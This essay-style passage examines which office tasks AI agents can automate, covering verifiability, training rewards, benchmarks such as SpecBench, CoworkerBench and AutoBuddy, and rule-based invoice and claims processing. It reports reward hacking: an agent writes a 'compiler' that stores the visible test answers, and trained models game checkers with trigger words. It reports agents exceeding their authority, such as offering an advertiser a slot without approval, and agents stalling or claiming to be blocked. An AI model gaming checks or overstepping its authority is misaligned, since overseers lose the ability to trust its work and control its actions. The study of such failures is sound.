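**Clear goals.** In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in one version with a complete brief and six that left something vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73.0 points. These measurements are harsh, because the scoring included restrictions that nobody had mentioned, and nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as failing to finish. But employers in ordinary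 offices also leave wishes unstated, and the broken restrictions are more worrying than the unfinished tasks because the work looks finished.

**Tolerance for error.** Researchers often measure a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. One researcher at Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. He expected the 90% horizon to be only hours or days even at the end of 2026. If these estimates are right, a firm that can't accept one failure in ten has to hand over much smaller tasks.

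Since January 1, 2025, German tenants have been able to object to an eviction notice by email. Before then, the objection needed a handwritten signature. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this change and many others in 312 legal questions whose answers depend on the date. Models answering from memory did very badly on changes made after their training ended. Giving them the version of the law in force on the relevant date helped substantially. Ordinary web search was unreliable and often led them to apply new law to old events. The models tested are no longer the newest, but newer models also have a date on which their training ended.

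The problem extends beyond law. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that language models do steadily worse as their training text and test text grow further apart in date, and that performance drops more on text written after the training text than on text written before it. Testing on old cases may not reveal this. According to *Drift Happens* (2026), the features that make a model accurate on data from its training period are the first to stop working as the data changes.

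### From specifying to verifying

*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) contrasts two kinds of software. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Today engineers can instead specify an objective and search for a neural network that meets it. Karpathy calls this approach "Software 2.0" and writes that it "easily automates what you can verify."

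Karpathy wrote that for a model to practise a task, the setting must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Matching last year's bank payments with invoices meets all three conditions, because a program can restore the unmatched records, run thousands of attempts and compare each one with the accountants' final matches. Calming an angry customer fails the first condition, because the customer will remember the earlier attempt.

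In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This law has five conditions. People agree on what a good solution is. Checking a solution takes seconds, and many solutions can be checked at once. The check closely tracks the true quality of a solution, and it can rank solutions, which gives the model more to learn from than a pass or a fail.

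Wei compares how hard tasks are to solve with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but moments to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Finding every false statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but learning whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, because any user can see whether it works. That seems too generous, since a user can see that a photograph loads but not whether a stranger can read everyone's messages.

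People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program. In the most favourable cases, a system can then guess an answer, check it and improve it. Google's AlphaEvolve does this with problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to verify. But Wei also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. This weakens the argument, because researchers would have seen similar success even if models had been improving just as fast at tasks nobody could score.

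An easy check also doesn't guarantee that anyone has trained a model on the task. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy as saying in 2026 that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Karpathy's example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because of what OpenAI chose to put in the training data. In this later view, nearly everything can eventually be automated, and verifiability mainly affects the order in which tasks are automated.

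Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to estimate that order for the whole American economy. They had a language model rate 17,951 work tasks on eight properties, including how someone could verify the result and how easily software could simulate the setting. Data entry keyers scored 76 out of 100 and payroll clerks 75, while chief executives ranked low. These ratings are a language model's estimates of how trainable the work is, and nobody has compared them with what labs went on to automate.

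### A check as a reward

An automatic check affects a model's training through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe the common method. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. A checker gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then scores each attempt against the others:

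score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to match a set of payments and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each correct attempt scores 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm then makes the choices in the two correct attempts more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

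No one tells the model which steps to take, so checking the answer can replace a written procedure. The lack of prescribed steps is also a weakness, because a correct answer earns the full reward even if the model reached it by bad reasoning.

The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If its mistakes are random, the strength of the learning signal is roughly 1 minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, minus the share of right answers it rejects. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves a signal of 0.7. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so buyers shouldn't count on this tolerance.

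### A check in daily use

Once a firm is using the model, software can check each result before anyone relies on it. If a result fails, the software runs the model again or passes the case to a person. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the check is perfect and each new attempt has the same chance of success. The firm then gets a correct result within three attempts in 99.9% of cases. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly on the same hard cases, so the gain is smaller, but the firm still knows which cases are left.

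Redwood Research attributes much of the recent progress on large software projects to this second use. The agents write tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails, so a poor early decision rarely ruins the project. Redwood separates tasks that a model can check for itself while working from tasks that only the developers can check, during training or evaluation. It judges that performance drops much more from the first group to the second than from the second to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

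Many office tasks can be checked in training but not in daily work, because the answer key exists only for old cases. When Vals AI tested summaries of legal documents for a February 2025 report, law firms supplied the points a good answer should contain, and an evaluating model marked each point as present or absent. The AI tools scored between 58.9% and 77.2%, and the lawyers scored 50.3%. Such a list could also be used as a reward in training. But a new contract comes without a list, and someone would have to read the contract to write one.

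Firms can use a second model as the checker, but it may miss many errors. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker, working without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect because their mistakes overlap. The votes of nine leading models contained about as much information as two independent votes.

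### Checks that models can game

Every practical check tests only part of what people want, and training strengthens whatever passes the check. Karpathy's review of 2025, as quoted by hsu.cy (2025), describes the rewards used in this kind of training as "non-gameable", but the evidence since then doesn't support that.

In a controlled experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any answer containing the word "python". The true success rate of the model trained with it fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar failure happened without tampering when a language model served as the judge, because it tended to approve answers that began like careful reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are therefore much more dangerous than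 random ones, even if they are rare at first.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem in 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not the hidden tests, which combined features as a real user would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests tried joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test needed both in one query. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was wider for weaker models and for larger programs, and among the worst cases it grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests instead of translating code.

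Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, where the agent passes the check without doing the task, but some of it is probably ordinary failure to make the parts work together. A buyer who sees only the passed tests can't tell which happened, and the software doesn't work in either case. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent is a sensible precaution.

### Slow results and tasks with no check

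Some results can be checked only after a long wait. In *RetailBench* (2026), agents run a simulated shop and choose its suppliers. They can see prices immediately, but poor quality shows up only later, in returns and bad reviews. Even in the best of the selected runs, the agent chose a product's highest-quality supplier only 34.65% of the time. The cheapest supplier may sometimes be the right choice, but the agents also looked up quality less consistently than price.

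*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a simulated software company with $1 million and 500 days to run it. Customers who disliked a decision might leave weeks later, and the agent had to infer why. Even in their best runs, only three models finished with more than $1 million, and none did as well as a program following fixed rules. Newer models may well do better, particularly if labs train on simulations like this one. Unlike a real company, the simulation meets Karpathy's conditions, because it can be reset and ends with a cash balance that anyone can read. Slow feedback also makes checking expensive in a real company, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues.

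AI systems do other tasks well without any automatic check, which is the best evidence against a strict reading of Wei's law. Language models were useful for conversation and drafting before training on checkable answers became common. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same small model, each with 5,000 prompts. One version was trained on mathematics problems, with a checker that compared its answers with a key. The other was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers scored its replies without a key.

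| Test | Before training | Maths with answer checker | Chat with preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The model trained on chat almost matched the model trained with a checker at mathematics and was far better at open-ended requests. A strict version of the law would not predict either result. However, another language model judged the open-ended answers, and such judges can favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The model trained with a checker also kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems. The reward model is itself a kind of check, built from many human opinions. It works when people can recognise a good answer by reading it, as they can with a polite email but much less so with medical advice.

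### Four tasks on a grid

Whether people can write down a task's steps and whether they can easily check its result are separate questions, so a task can fall into any of four groups.

| | Cheap to check | Expensive or slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-definable** | Reconciling accounts | (almost empty) |
| **Not rule-definable** | Sorting handwritten post | Summarising a contract; writing a strategy |

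Reconciling accounts, in the narrow sense of matching two sets of records, belongs at the top left. The rules can use dates, amounts and reference numbers, and the check is whether the balances agree with nothing left over. This check can still miss a wrong match. If a customer owes two $500 invoices, the totals will agree even if the software marks the wrong one as paid.

The top right is almost empty because anyone who has the rules and the inputs can check a result by reapplying the rules, which takes software very little computation. The exceptions are cases where the inputs have been lost, such as a decision based on an unrecorded phone call. Reapplying the rules also can't show that the rules were bad.

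Sorting handwritten post belongs at the bottom left. A person can check a reading at a glance, but the Postal Service can't have someone check every letter. It can instead compare each reading with a list of real addresses, which catches a street number that doesn't exist but not a 1 misread as a 7 when both houses exist.

A contract summary is a borderline case. A lawyer can check each sentence against the contract, but has to read the whole contract to be sure that nothing important is missing. Omissions are common. In *Gavel* (2026), a test of legal summaries, most models lost more marks for leaving things out than for adding things that don't belong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries captured 63.6% of the expected information for the shortest group of cases and 47.9% for the longest.

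Software can make omissions easier to find. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a system on hospital records to predict which sentences clinicians would put in a summary, and then flag those an AI summary had left out. In a review of 25 hospital stays, the system flagged an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on a language model throughout. A similar tool for contracts would move the task towards the left of the grid, but the clinicians' review did not measure how many omissions both methods missed.

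Writing a strategy belongs at the bottom right. Some parts are easy to check, such as whether the budget adds up. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tested five leading models on dividing money between business units. All of them produced plans with a valid structure, but they differed sharply in strategic judgement. A company that adopts one of these plans may wait five years to see the results, and by then a recession or a rival's mistake may have mattered more than the plan did. It will also never see how the plans it rejected would have turned out.

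## Are the inputs, outputs and authority inside the task?

A bounded task has to include its inputs, the means of producing its output and the authority to act. If any of these is missing, software can get stuck even when the rules are clear and the results are easy to check, as in matching invoices with orders. An unusually low price may be right because a salesperson agreed to it over the phone, but the software can't look that up. Or the software may correctly conclude that the firm should pay, but have no way of entering a payment.

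### Digital and partly digital work

Office tasks done entirely on a computer can still be hard to hand over, because they can depend on facts that no computer holds. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, had a language model sort the tasks of American occupations into digital and physical ones. By this measure, 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. But a manager doing a digital task may need to know, for example, which of two team leaders is about to resign.

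Documents can also be only partly digital. A scanned invoice is a picture, so software has to recognize the characters and work out which number is the total before it can compare that total with an order. An email is already text, but the order number and deadline aren't labelled. An email may also depend on information it doesn't contain. "Same as last time, but skip the blue ones" is clear only to someone who can find out what was ordered last time. In a fully digital order, each item and quantity has its own labelled field, so a program can read them without interpreting anything.

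Whether software can complete a task depends as much on the required output as on the input. While German law still required a handwritten signature on a tenant's objection to an eviction notice, software could not have completed the objection, however well it wrote the letter.

### A checklist for the boundary

Four questions show whether a task is really bounded. The examples here are for paying a supplier's invoice.

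| Question | Inside the task | Outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Is every fact the decision needs in the record? | The order, delivery note and invoice are all on file | A warehouse worker remembers that half the boxes arrived wet |
| Can the system act on the target program? | It can enter the payment | It can only email someone who enters the payment |
| Can the action be undone? | The payment waits in a queue until 5 p.m. | The money has left the bank |
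| Whose decision is it? | The firm allows automatic payment up to $1,000 | The finance director decides on this supplier |

Experienced staff find the first question hard to answer because they often don't notice what they know. A firm can check by giving the complete file to a competent clerk from another office and forbidding phone calls. Anything the clerk would need to ask about is a missing input.

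A mistake does more harm when the action can't be undone, although this doesn't affect whether software can perform the action. A firm can often make an action reversible by delaying it, as with the payment queue. This works less well for messages, because a customer who has read an offer will remember it even if the firm withdraws it.

Authority also differs from access. An agent using a manager's login can approve any discount the manager can, but it can't tell from the login which ones the manager would want to discuss with someone first.

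### Simon's alternative to flexibility

When a task fails one of these tests, a firm can look for a more capable system or change the task. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Herbert Simon argued that a controlled environment can replace flexibility. One of his examples was a many-celled animal, which shields its inner cells from changing conditions outside.

Office forms do the same for software. Suppose an employee emails, "Could I have the last week of June off, if Dana is back by then?" To process this, a system has to work out the dates, who Dana is and when Dana will return. A form can instead have fields for the first day, the last day, the type of leave and the name of a colleague who has agreed to cover. It can reject an end date before the start date and automatically send the request to the right manager. A simple program can then do most of the work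 that previously needed a person to read the email.

Forms are still useful, though the case for them may be weaker than it was in 1960 because a language model can read the original email. A model can't extract a fact that the employee left out, whereas a form can require the employee to supply it before submitting.

But forms move work to the person filling them in, who now has to arrange cover and choose between "personal" and "family" leave. People pick the wrong category, or choose "Other" and type a paragraph, which brings back the original problem. A firm can make its employees use a form, but it has much less control over how customers, courts or large suppliers write to it.

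### Working through code or through screens

The other programs an office uses are also part of the environment. Software can operate them through their screens, as the script and the agent at the Brazilian clinic did. It can also use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program read and change another's records without searching for menus or buttons.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 729 tasks from three business platforms: ServiceNow, which handles IT requests; GitLab, which manages software projects; and ERPNext, which covers areas such as accounts and stock. All the researchers work for ServiceNow, so they have an interest in how people automate such platforms.

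They tested three kinds of agent, each on the same four language models. A web agent clicked and typed in a browser. A terminal agent wrote and ran short pieces of code that called the API. A tool-use agent chose from a menu of ready-made commands, such as one for creating a record.

| Model | Menu of commands | Browser | Code and API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
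| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

*Share of tasks completed, with the average cost per task in brackets.*

Three of the four models were about equally accurate whether they used code or a browser, so the main advantage of code was its lower cost. Using the browser cost two to eight times as much because the agent had to process a description or picture of each page.

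The menus did badly mainly because they lacked commands the tasks needed. Asked to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue, the tool-use agent found the iPad but had no command for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket. A longer menu didn't necessarily help. Agents completed less than a fifth of the tasks with ServiceNow's 83 narrow commands, but more than half with ERPNext's seven, which worked on any type of record. In a further test, a single general-purpose command closed most of the gap with the terminal agent. A buyer who hears that a product "connects to" a program therefore still needs to find out which actions it can take there.

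Some actions were much easier on the screen than through the API. In ServiceNow, an administrator can temporarily act as another user with two clicks in a browser. The terminal agent found an API command that seemed right and returned a success message, but it changed nothing. The switch required capturing and resending the browser cookies that track the session, which none of the agents discovered, and the terminal agent failed every task of this type. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent missed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent missed. Giving one agent both methods raised Claude Opus 4.6's ServiceNow score from 79.1% to 83.0% but did not help Sonnet.

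An agent can also need facts that the API doesn't make clear. ERPNext's "so_required" setting, for example, allows invoices without a sales order when switched on, the opposite of what its name suggests. The agent learned this by trial and error. In a separate test, letting agents save such discoveries for later tasks cut the average cost of a ServiceNow task by 44%.

Bechard and colleagues advise software companies to let the API do everything a user can do on the screen. This applies Simon's approach to programs, and it seems right. But their tasks were simple, mostly needing only a few API calls on one platform, and none ran over several sessions or required a person's approval. The automatic tests checked for the requested change but not for unintended ones, which a separate audit found were rare. Even the best agents failed about a fifth of the tasks.

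### Whose decision is it?

A terminal agent with full access to a company's records may be unable to determine which changes it is authorized to make. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 100 simulated workdays.

In each one, an agent takes a job in a small organisation, and the jobs cover 60 occupations. The agent starts with the material a newcomer would receive, such as a staff handbook, and receives work through email, chat and a calendar. Language models play its colleagues, each with their own goals and authority. The tasks are ordinary, such as updating a schedule or writing to a customer. Another language model then grades the day against a list of things the agent had to do or avoid, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement.

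In one task, the agent is programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings, tell several departments and deal with an advertiser whose slot has disappeared. A contract in its files shows that the sales manager must approve any replacement slot before the advertiser hears about it. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best model in the study, did this correctly in one of three attempts. In the other two, it rebuilt the schedule but offered the advertiser a slot without approval. In one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

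Barres and colleagues ran 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort three times on each task. At its highest effort, Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times. A firm that relies on the agent every day needs the 50.0% figure, because trying the agent until it succeeded would give a result close to 84.0%.

On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent could meet alone with what it had, and 69.7% of the organizational checks, which depended on other people's knowledge, interests or authority. Some of the organizational checks covered discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private, and the agents passed 61.3% of these. The three strongest combinations passed 74.1% of the discretion and fairness checks and 96.1% of the technical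 ones.

When models failed to be discreet, they most often revealed a secret in the act of refusing to tell it. A person might do the same by answering a question about an absent colleague with "I can't discuss medical matters". Raising a model's reasoning effort cut failures to hold back, such as these, by only 10%, compared with 30% for failures to do something required.

Agents would probably score higher on a random sample of office tasks, because Barres and colleagues selected these tasks for difficulty. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidates, and an automatic filter for quality, variety and difficulty left 510. Researchers revised the most promising and accepted 100, each of which at least one of four trial models had failed at least once. The researchers also deliberately kept the technical work easy and made the organizational side hard, which partly explains the gap between technical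 and organizational checks. The results still show that an agent can do nearly all the visible work correctly and yet exceed its authority.

Professionals also found the workdays hard. In a study of 54 professionals, those working alone met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays. An AI assistant raised the share of checks met by about 20 percentage points. The comparison with agents was unfair to the professionals, because they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. Of the 286 missed checks they explained, they said they would definitely or probably have met 204 in their own jobs. On tasks where agents and professionals faced the same checks, the average agent led by 26 points on technical checks but by only one point on discretion and fairness, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing the agent with a hurried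 newcomer would therefore not solve the problem. A long-serving employee might do much better, but the study did not test one.

A second AI model is also a poor safeguard unless someone has written down what to look for. Barres and colleagues showed five models the records of completed workdays without the list of checks and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. Often they identified the relevant action and judged it acceptable. One wrote that the advertising slot was the agent's "to schedule". A firm that wants an agent to respect limits on its authority needs to state them in the agent's instructions and in whatever checks its work.

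The study's simulated colleagues may also be more patient than real ones, and human reviewers found the model that graded the runs slightly lenient, so the true pass rates may be lower.

### Finding the task in the first place

A bounded task has a fixed start, but office work often begins with a sentence halfway down an email. In *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers measured how well agents find and do such work. They simulated six months in a company and hid 120 tasks among its employees' emails, chats, calendars and files. An agent first had to list what an employee still needed to do. It then carried out each real task it had found, and software compared the company's records before and after.

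Across 17 models, the score for the whole process ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, where 1 means finding and completing every task. Weak models failed mostly at finding the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, missed about 60 of the 120 in each run. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall score, found 95% of the tasks and lost marks mostly in carrying them out. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% but ranked seventh overall because, in 41% of the tasks it attempted, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked.

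Stopping to ask isn't always a mistake. Two requests on the same day often concerned the same customer account, and agents took them for conflicting instructions. In a real office, a short question might settle this, but in this test the agent had advance permission for every change and nobody replied. GPT-6.1 Sol's low score may partly reflect caution that an employer would welcome.

The scoring penalized unnecessary work much less. Across all the runs, agents listed 1,663 tasks that weren't theirs to do. About 60% were requests that someone had already answered, and 28% belonged to a colleague. Grok 4.7 treated 88% of the finished requests on its lists as still open, yet came fourth overall, because the test never let agents carry out these false tasks. In a real accounts department, an agent that reopens an old request might pay the same invoice twice.

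A firm can avoid much of this difficulty by defining exactly what starts the task. If customers request refunds through a form that opens a numbered case, the software doesn't have to decide which emails contain a request, and it can check whether the case is closed. Where this isn't possible, the software's ability to find the work is worth testing separately, because Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between how accurately a model listed tasks and how well it did them.

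### Specified tasks and freelance projects

In 2025, two tests of longer professional work gave such different results that people could use one to argue that AI was close to replacing office workers and the other to argue that it could hardly do anything.

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. A typical task has a detailed request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer. Other professionals compared an AI model's product with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

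For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected whole projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the website Upwork. The projects included product animations, architectural plans and music arrangements. Three people compared each AI result with the freelancer's. The AI result counted as a success if most of them judged it at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

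| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240 |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best later score found | None | 15.8% |

The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a comparison published by the research group Epoch AI. The 15.8% is Claude Fable 5's score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In July, Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1%, apparently because testers had finished only 218 of the 240 projects by then (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026). Stronger models have come out since, so both tests may understate what AI can do now.

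The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both test bounded tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't show that AI does well on bounded tasks and badly on unbounded ones. Brand and Burnham point out that each test gives the model all the information it needs at the start and allows no conversation afterwards. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to a client, and GDPval excludes communication with other people and work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge. A missing input therefore can't explain most of the difference.

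Boundedness matters within GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 then did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. The freelance projects may also have a less clear endpoint. Their makers tried scoring them against lists of requirements, but found that a design could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

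Grading probably explains little of the difference in results between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, graders compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. GDPval may be harsher on usable work, since experts judged about half of GPT-5's losing products to be acceptable but weaker than the human's. The Remote Labor Index's graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

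The type of output seems to matter most. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 45.6% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, with some having more than one of these problems. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Even if every deliverable with a file problem had otherwise been acceptable, the best score would have been only about 20%. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection, and many of the failures were on work that required a model to inspect its own output and detect errors.

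Poor tools also held the models back at first. According to Brand and Burnham, the early tests allowed only an hour per project, and the computers lacked much of the relevant software. By the time of the 15.8% score, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and used a second agent to criticise the work before submission. Better equipment therefore explains part of the rise, but not all of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements.

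Project length is a less convincing explanation. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but in the Remote Labor Index their success rate did not fall as the time a person would need increased. Models could not do some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. A fairer test of boundedness would keep the output the same, for instance a spreadsheet, and vary only how much of the necessary information the model receives at the start.

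## Clerical tasks automated by fixed rules

Paying a supplier is a bounded task when the order, the delivery record and the invoice are all on file. Accounting software can then do it by comparing a few numbers. Health insurers and tax offices use the same approach on a far larger scale.

### Matching invoices with orders

Suppose a firm orders $1,200 of goods and sets its software to pay invoices automatically if they are no more than 2% above the order, which makes the limit $1,224. The software pays an invoice for $1,218 but holds one for $1,236 as an exception until a clerk releases it.

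Accountants call the 2% margin a tolerance. Infor's *Match tolerances* states that without one, a person has to deal with every invoice that doesn't match exactly, even if it is off by a few cents because of rounding.

Checking only the total could miss a supplier who delivers 100 units and bills for 101, because the $1,212 invoice would be only 1% over. Three-way matching would catch the discrepancy by comparing the invoice with both the order and the record of what arrived. Workday, which makes accounting software, describes this as the most common method. Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching* also describes a version that compares the invoice with the quantity the firm accepted, so the check can take into account an inspector's record that half the boxes arrived wet.

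With three-way matching and no tolerance on quantity, the same order could have any of these results:

| Invoice | Units received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units at $12.18 | 100 | Pay |
| 100 units at $12.36 | 100 | Exception: price |
| 101 units at $12 | 100 | Exception: quantity |
| 60 units at $12 | 60 | Pay, and leave 40 units open |
| 100 units at $12 | 60 | Exception: quantity |
| A second invoice for the same 100 units | 100 | Exception: already billed |
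| No order number | Unknown | Exception: nothing to compare |

To handle part deliveries, the software has to keep a running total of the units received and billed on each order. This total also catches duplicate invoices, even when the supplier has sent a bill again under a new number, because the order has no unbilled units left. Comparing invoice numbers catches only duplicates with the same number. When an invoice has no order number, a clerk has to find out who ordered the goods and whether that person was allowed to.

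The straight-through rate is the share of cases that software completes without human involvement. If the firm's software pays 850 of 1,000 invoices this way, the rate is 85%. The firm could immediately increase the rate by raising the tolerance from 2% to 5%, but the software would then pay the $1,236 invoice too. A supplier who learned of the 2% tolerance could also add 1.9% to every bill, which would cost the firm $19,000 on orders worth $1 million. On a single $500,000 machine, the 2% tolerance would allow an overcharge of $10,000. Microsoft's *Examples* of matching policies show that a firm can set the limit as a percentage, an amount or both.

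The automation rate also depends on which step counts as the end of the process. Desktop Underwriter, software from the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, can recommend approving a loan within minutes. The lender still has to check the borrower's documents, so an automatic recommendation doesn't mean the whole loan was processed automatically.

### Medicare claims

Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older and some disabled people, pays doctors and hospitals through private contractors. These contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023 and paid about $431.5 billion, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) by MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress. Nearly all the claims arrive electronically, with standard codes for the diagnosis and the service, so the software doesn't have to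 interpret prose.

The software first confirms that each claim is complete and that the patient is enrolled. It then looks for duplicates and rejects exact copies automatically. It checks near copies further or sends them to a person, because two claims for the same procedure on the same day may be for the patient's left and right sides. Finally, it applies Medicare's payment rules, including more than 4.5 million checks on the codes for outpatient and similar services. These catch, for example, a claim for trimming 13 toenails or a separate charge for a heart rhythm strip that is already part of a full electrocardiogram.

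Few claims get a closer look from a person. In 2012, contractors reviewed about 1.4 million of more than a billion claims, according to a government audit reported by AAPC, a trade body for medical coders. That figure covers only reviews in which the contractor might ask for medical records, so people may have worked on some of the other claims too.

Medicare also measures improper payments by examining a random sample of about 37,500 claims a year. The rate was 6.55% in fiscal year 2025, and ranged from 3.2% for inpatient hospital care to 24.2% for suppliers of medical equipment. Missing or insufficient documents accounted for 68% of the improper payments, and all other causes amounted to about 2.1% of total payments. The software normally sees only the claim, not the patient's records, so the improper payment rate is not the software's error rate.

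People also make many mistakes with claims. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) audited a statistical sample of claims that a contractor's employees had handled over six months. It estimated that the employees had decided about 5.5 million claims and that 13% of those decisions did not follow the department's guidance. The figures give reason to doubt that clerks would be more accurate than software, but they don't show that software is more accurate, because the two programs define errors differently.

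A false claim can pass every check if it is filled in properly. In March 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, described 15 providers who allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for urinary catheters they never supplied. Rules about codes cannot establish whether catheters reached a patient's home. To find such schemes, Medicare searches for unusual billing patterns across many claims and then sends investigators.

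### Tax returns and benefits in Sweden

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that 13 Swedish agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them with no human involvement, and none of the agencies used AI to make decisions.

The office's full report, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), examines three processes closely.

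| Process, 2019 | Decisions | Fully automatic | Later checks on automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 6.7 million | 89.7% of returns | A small sample, which leaves out returns that taxpayers approved unchanged |
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | None after June 2020 |
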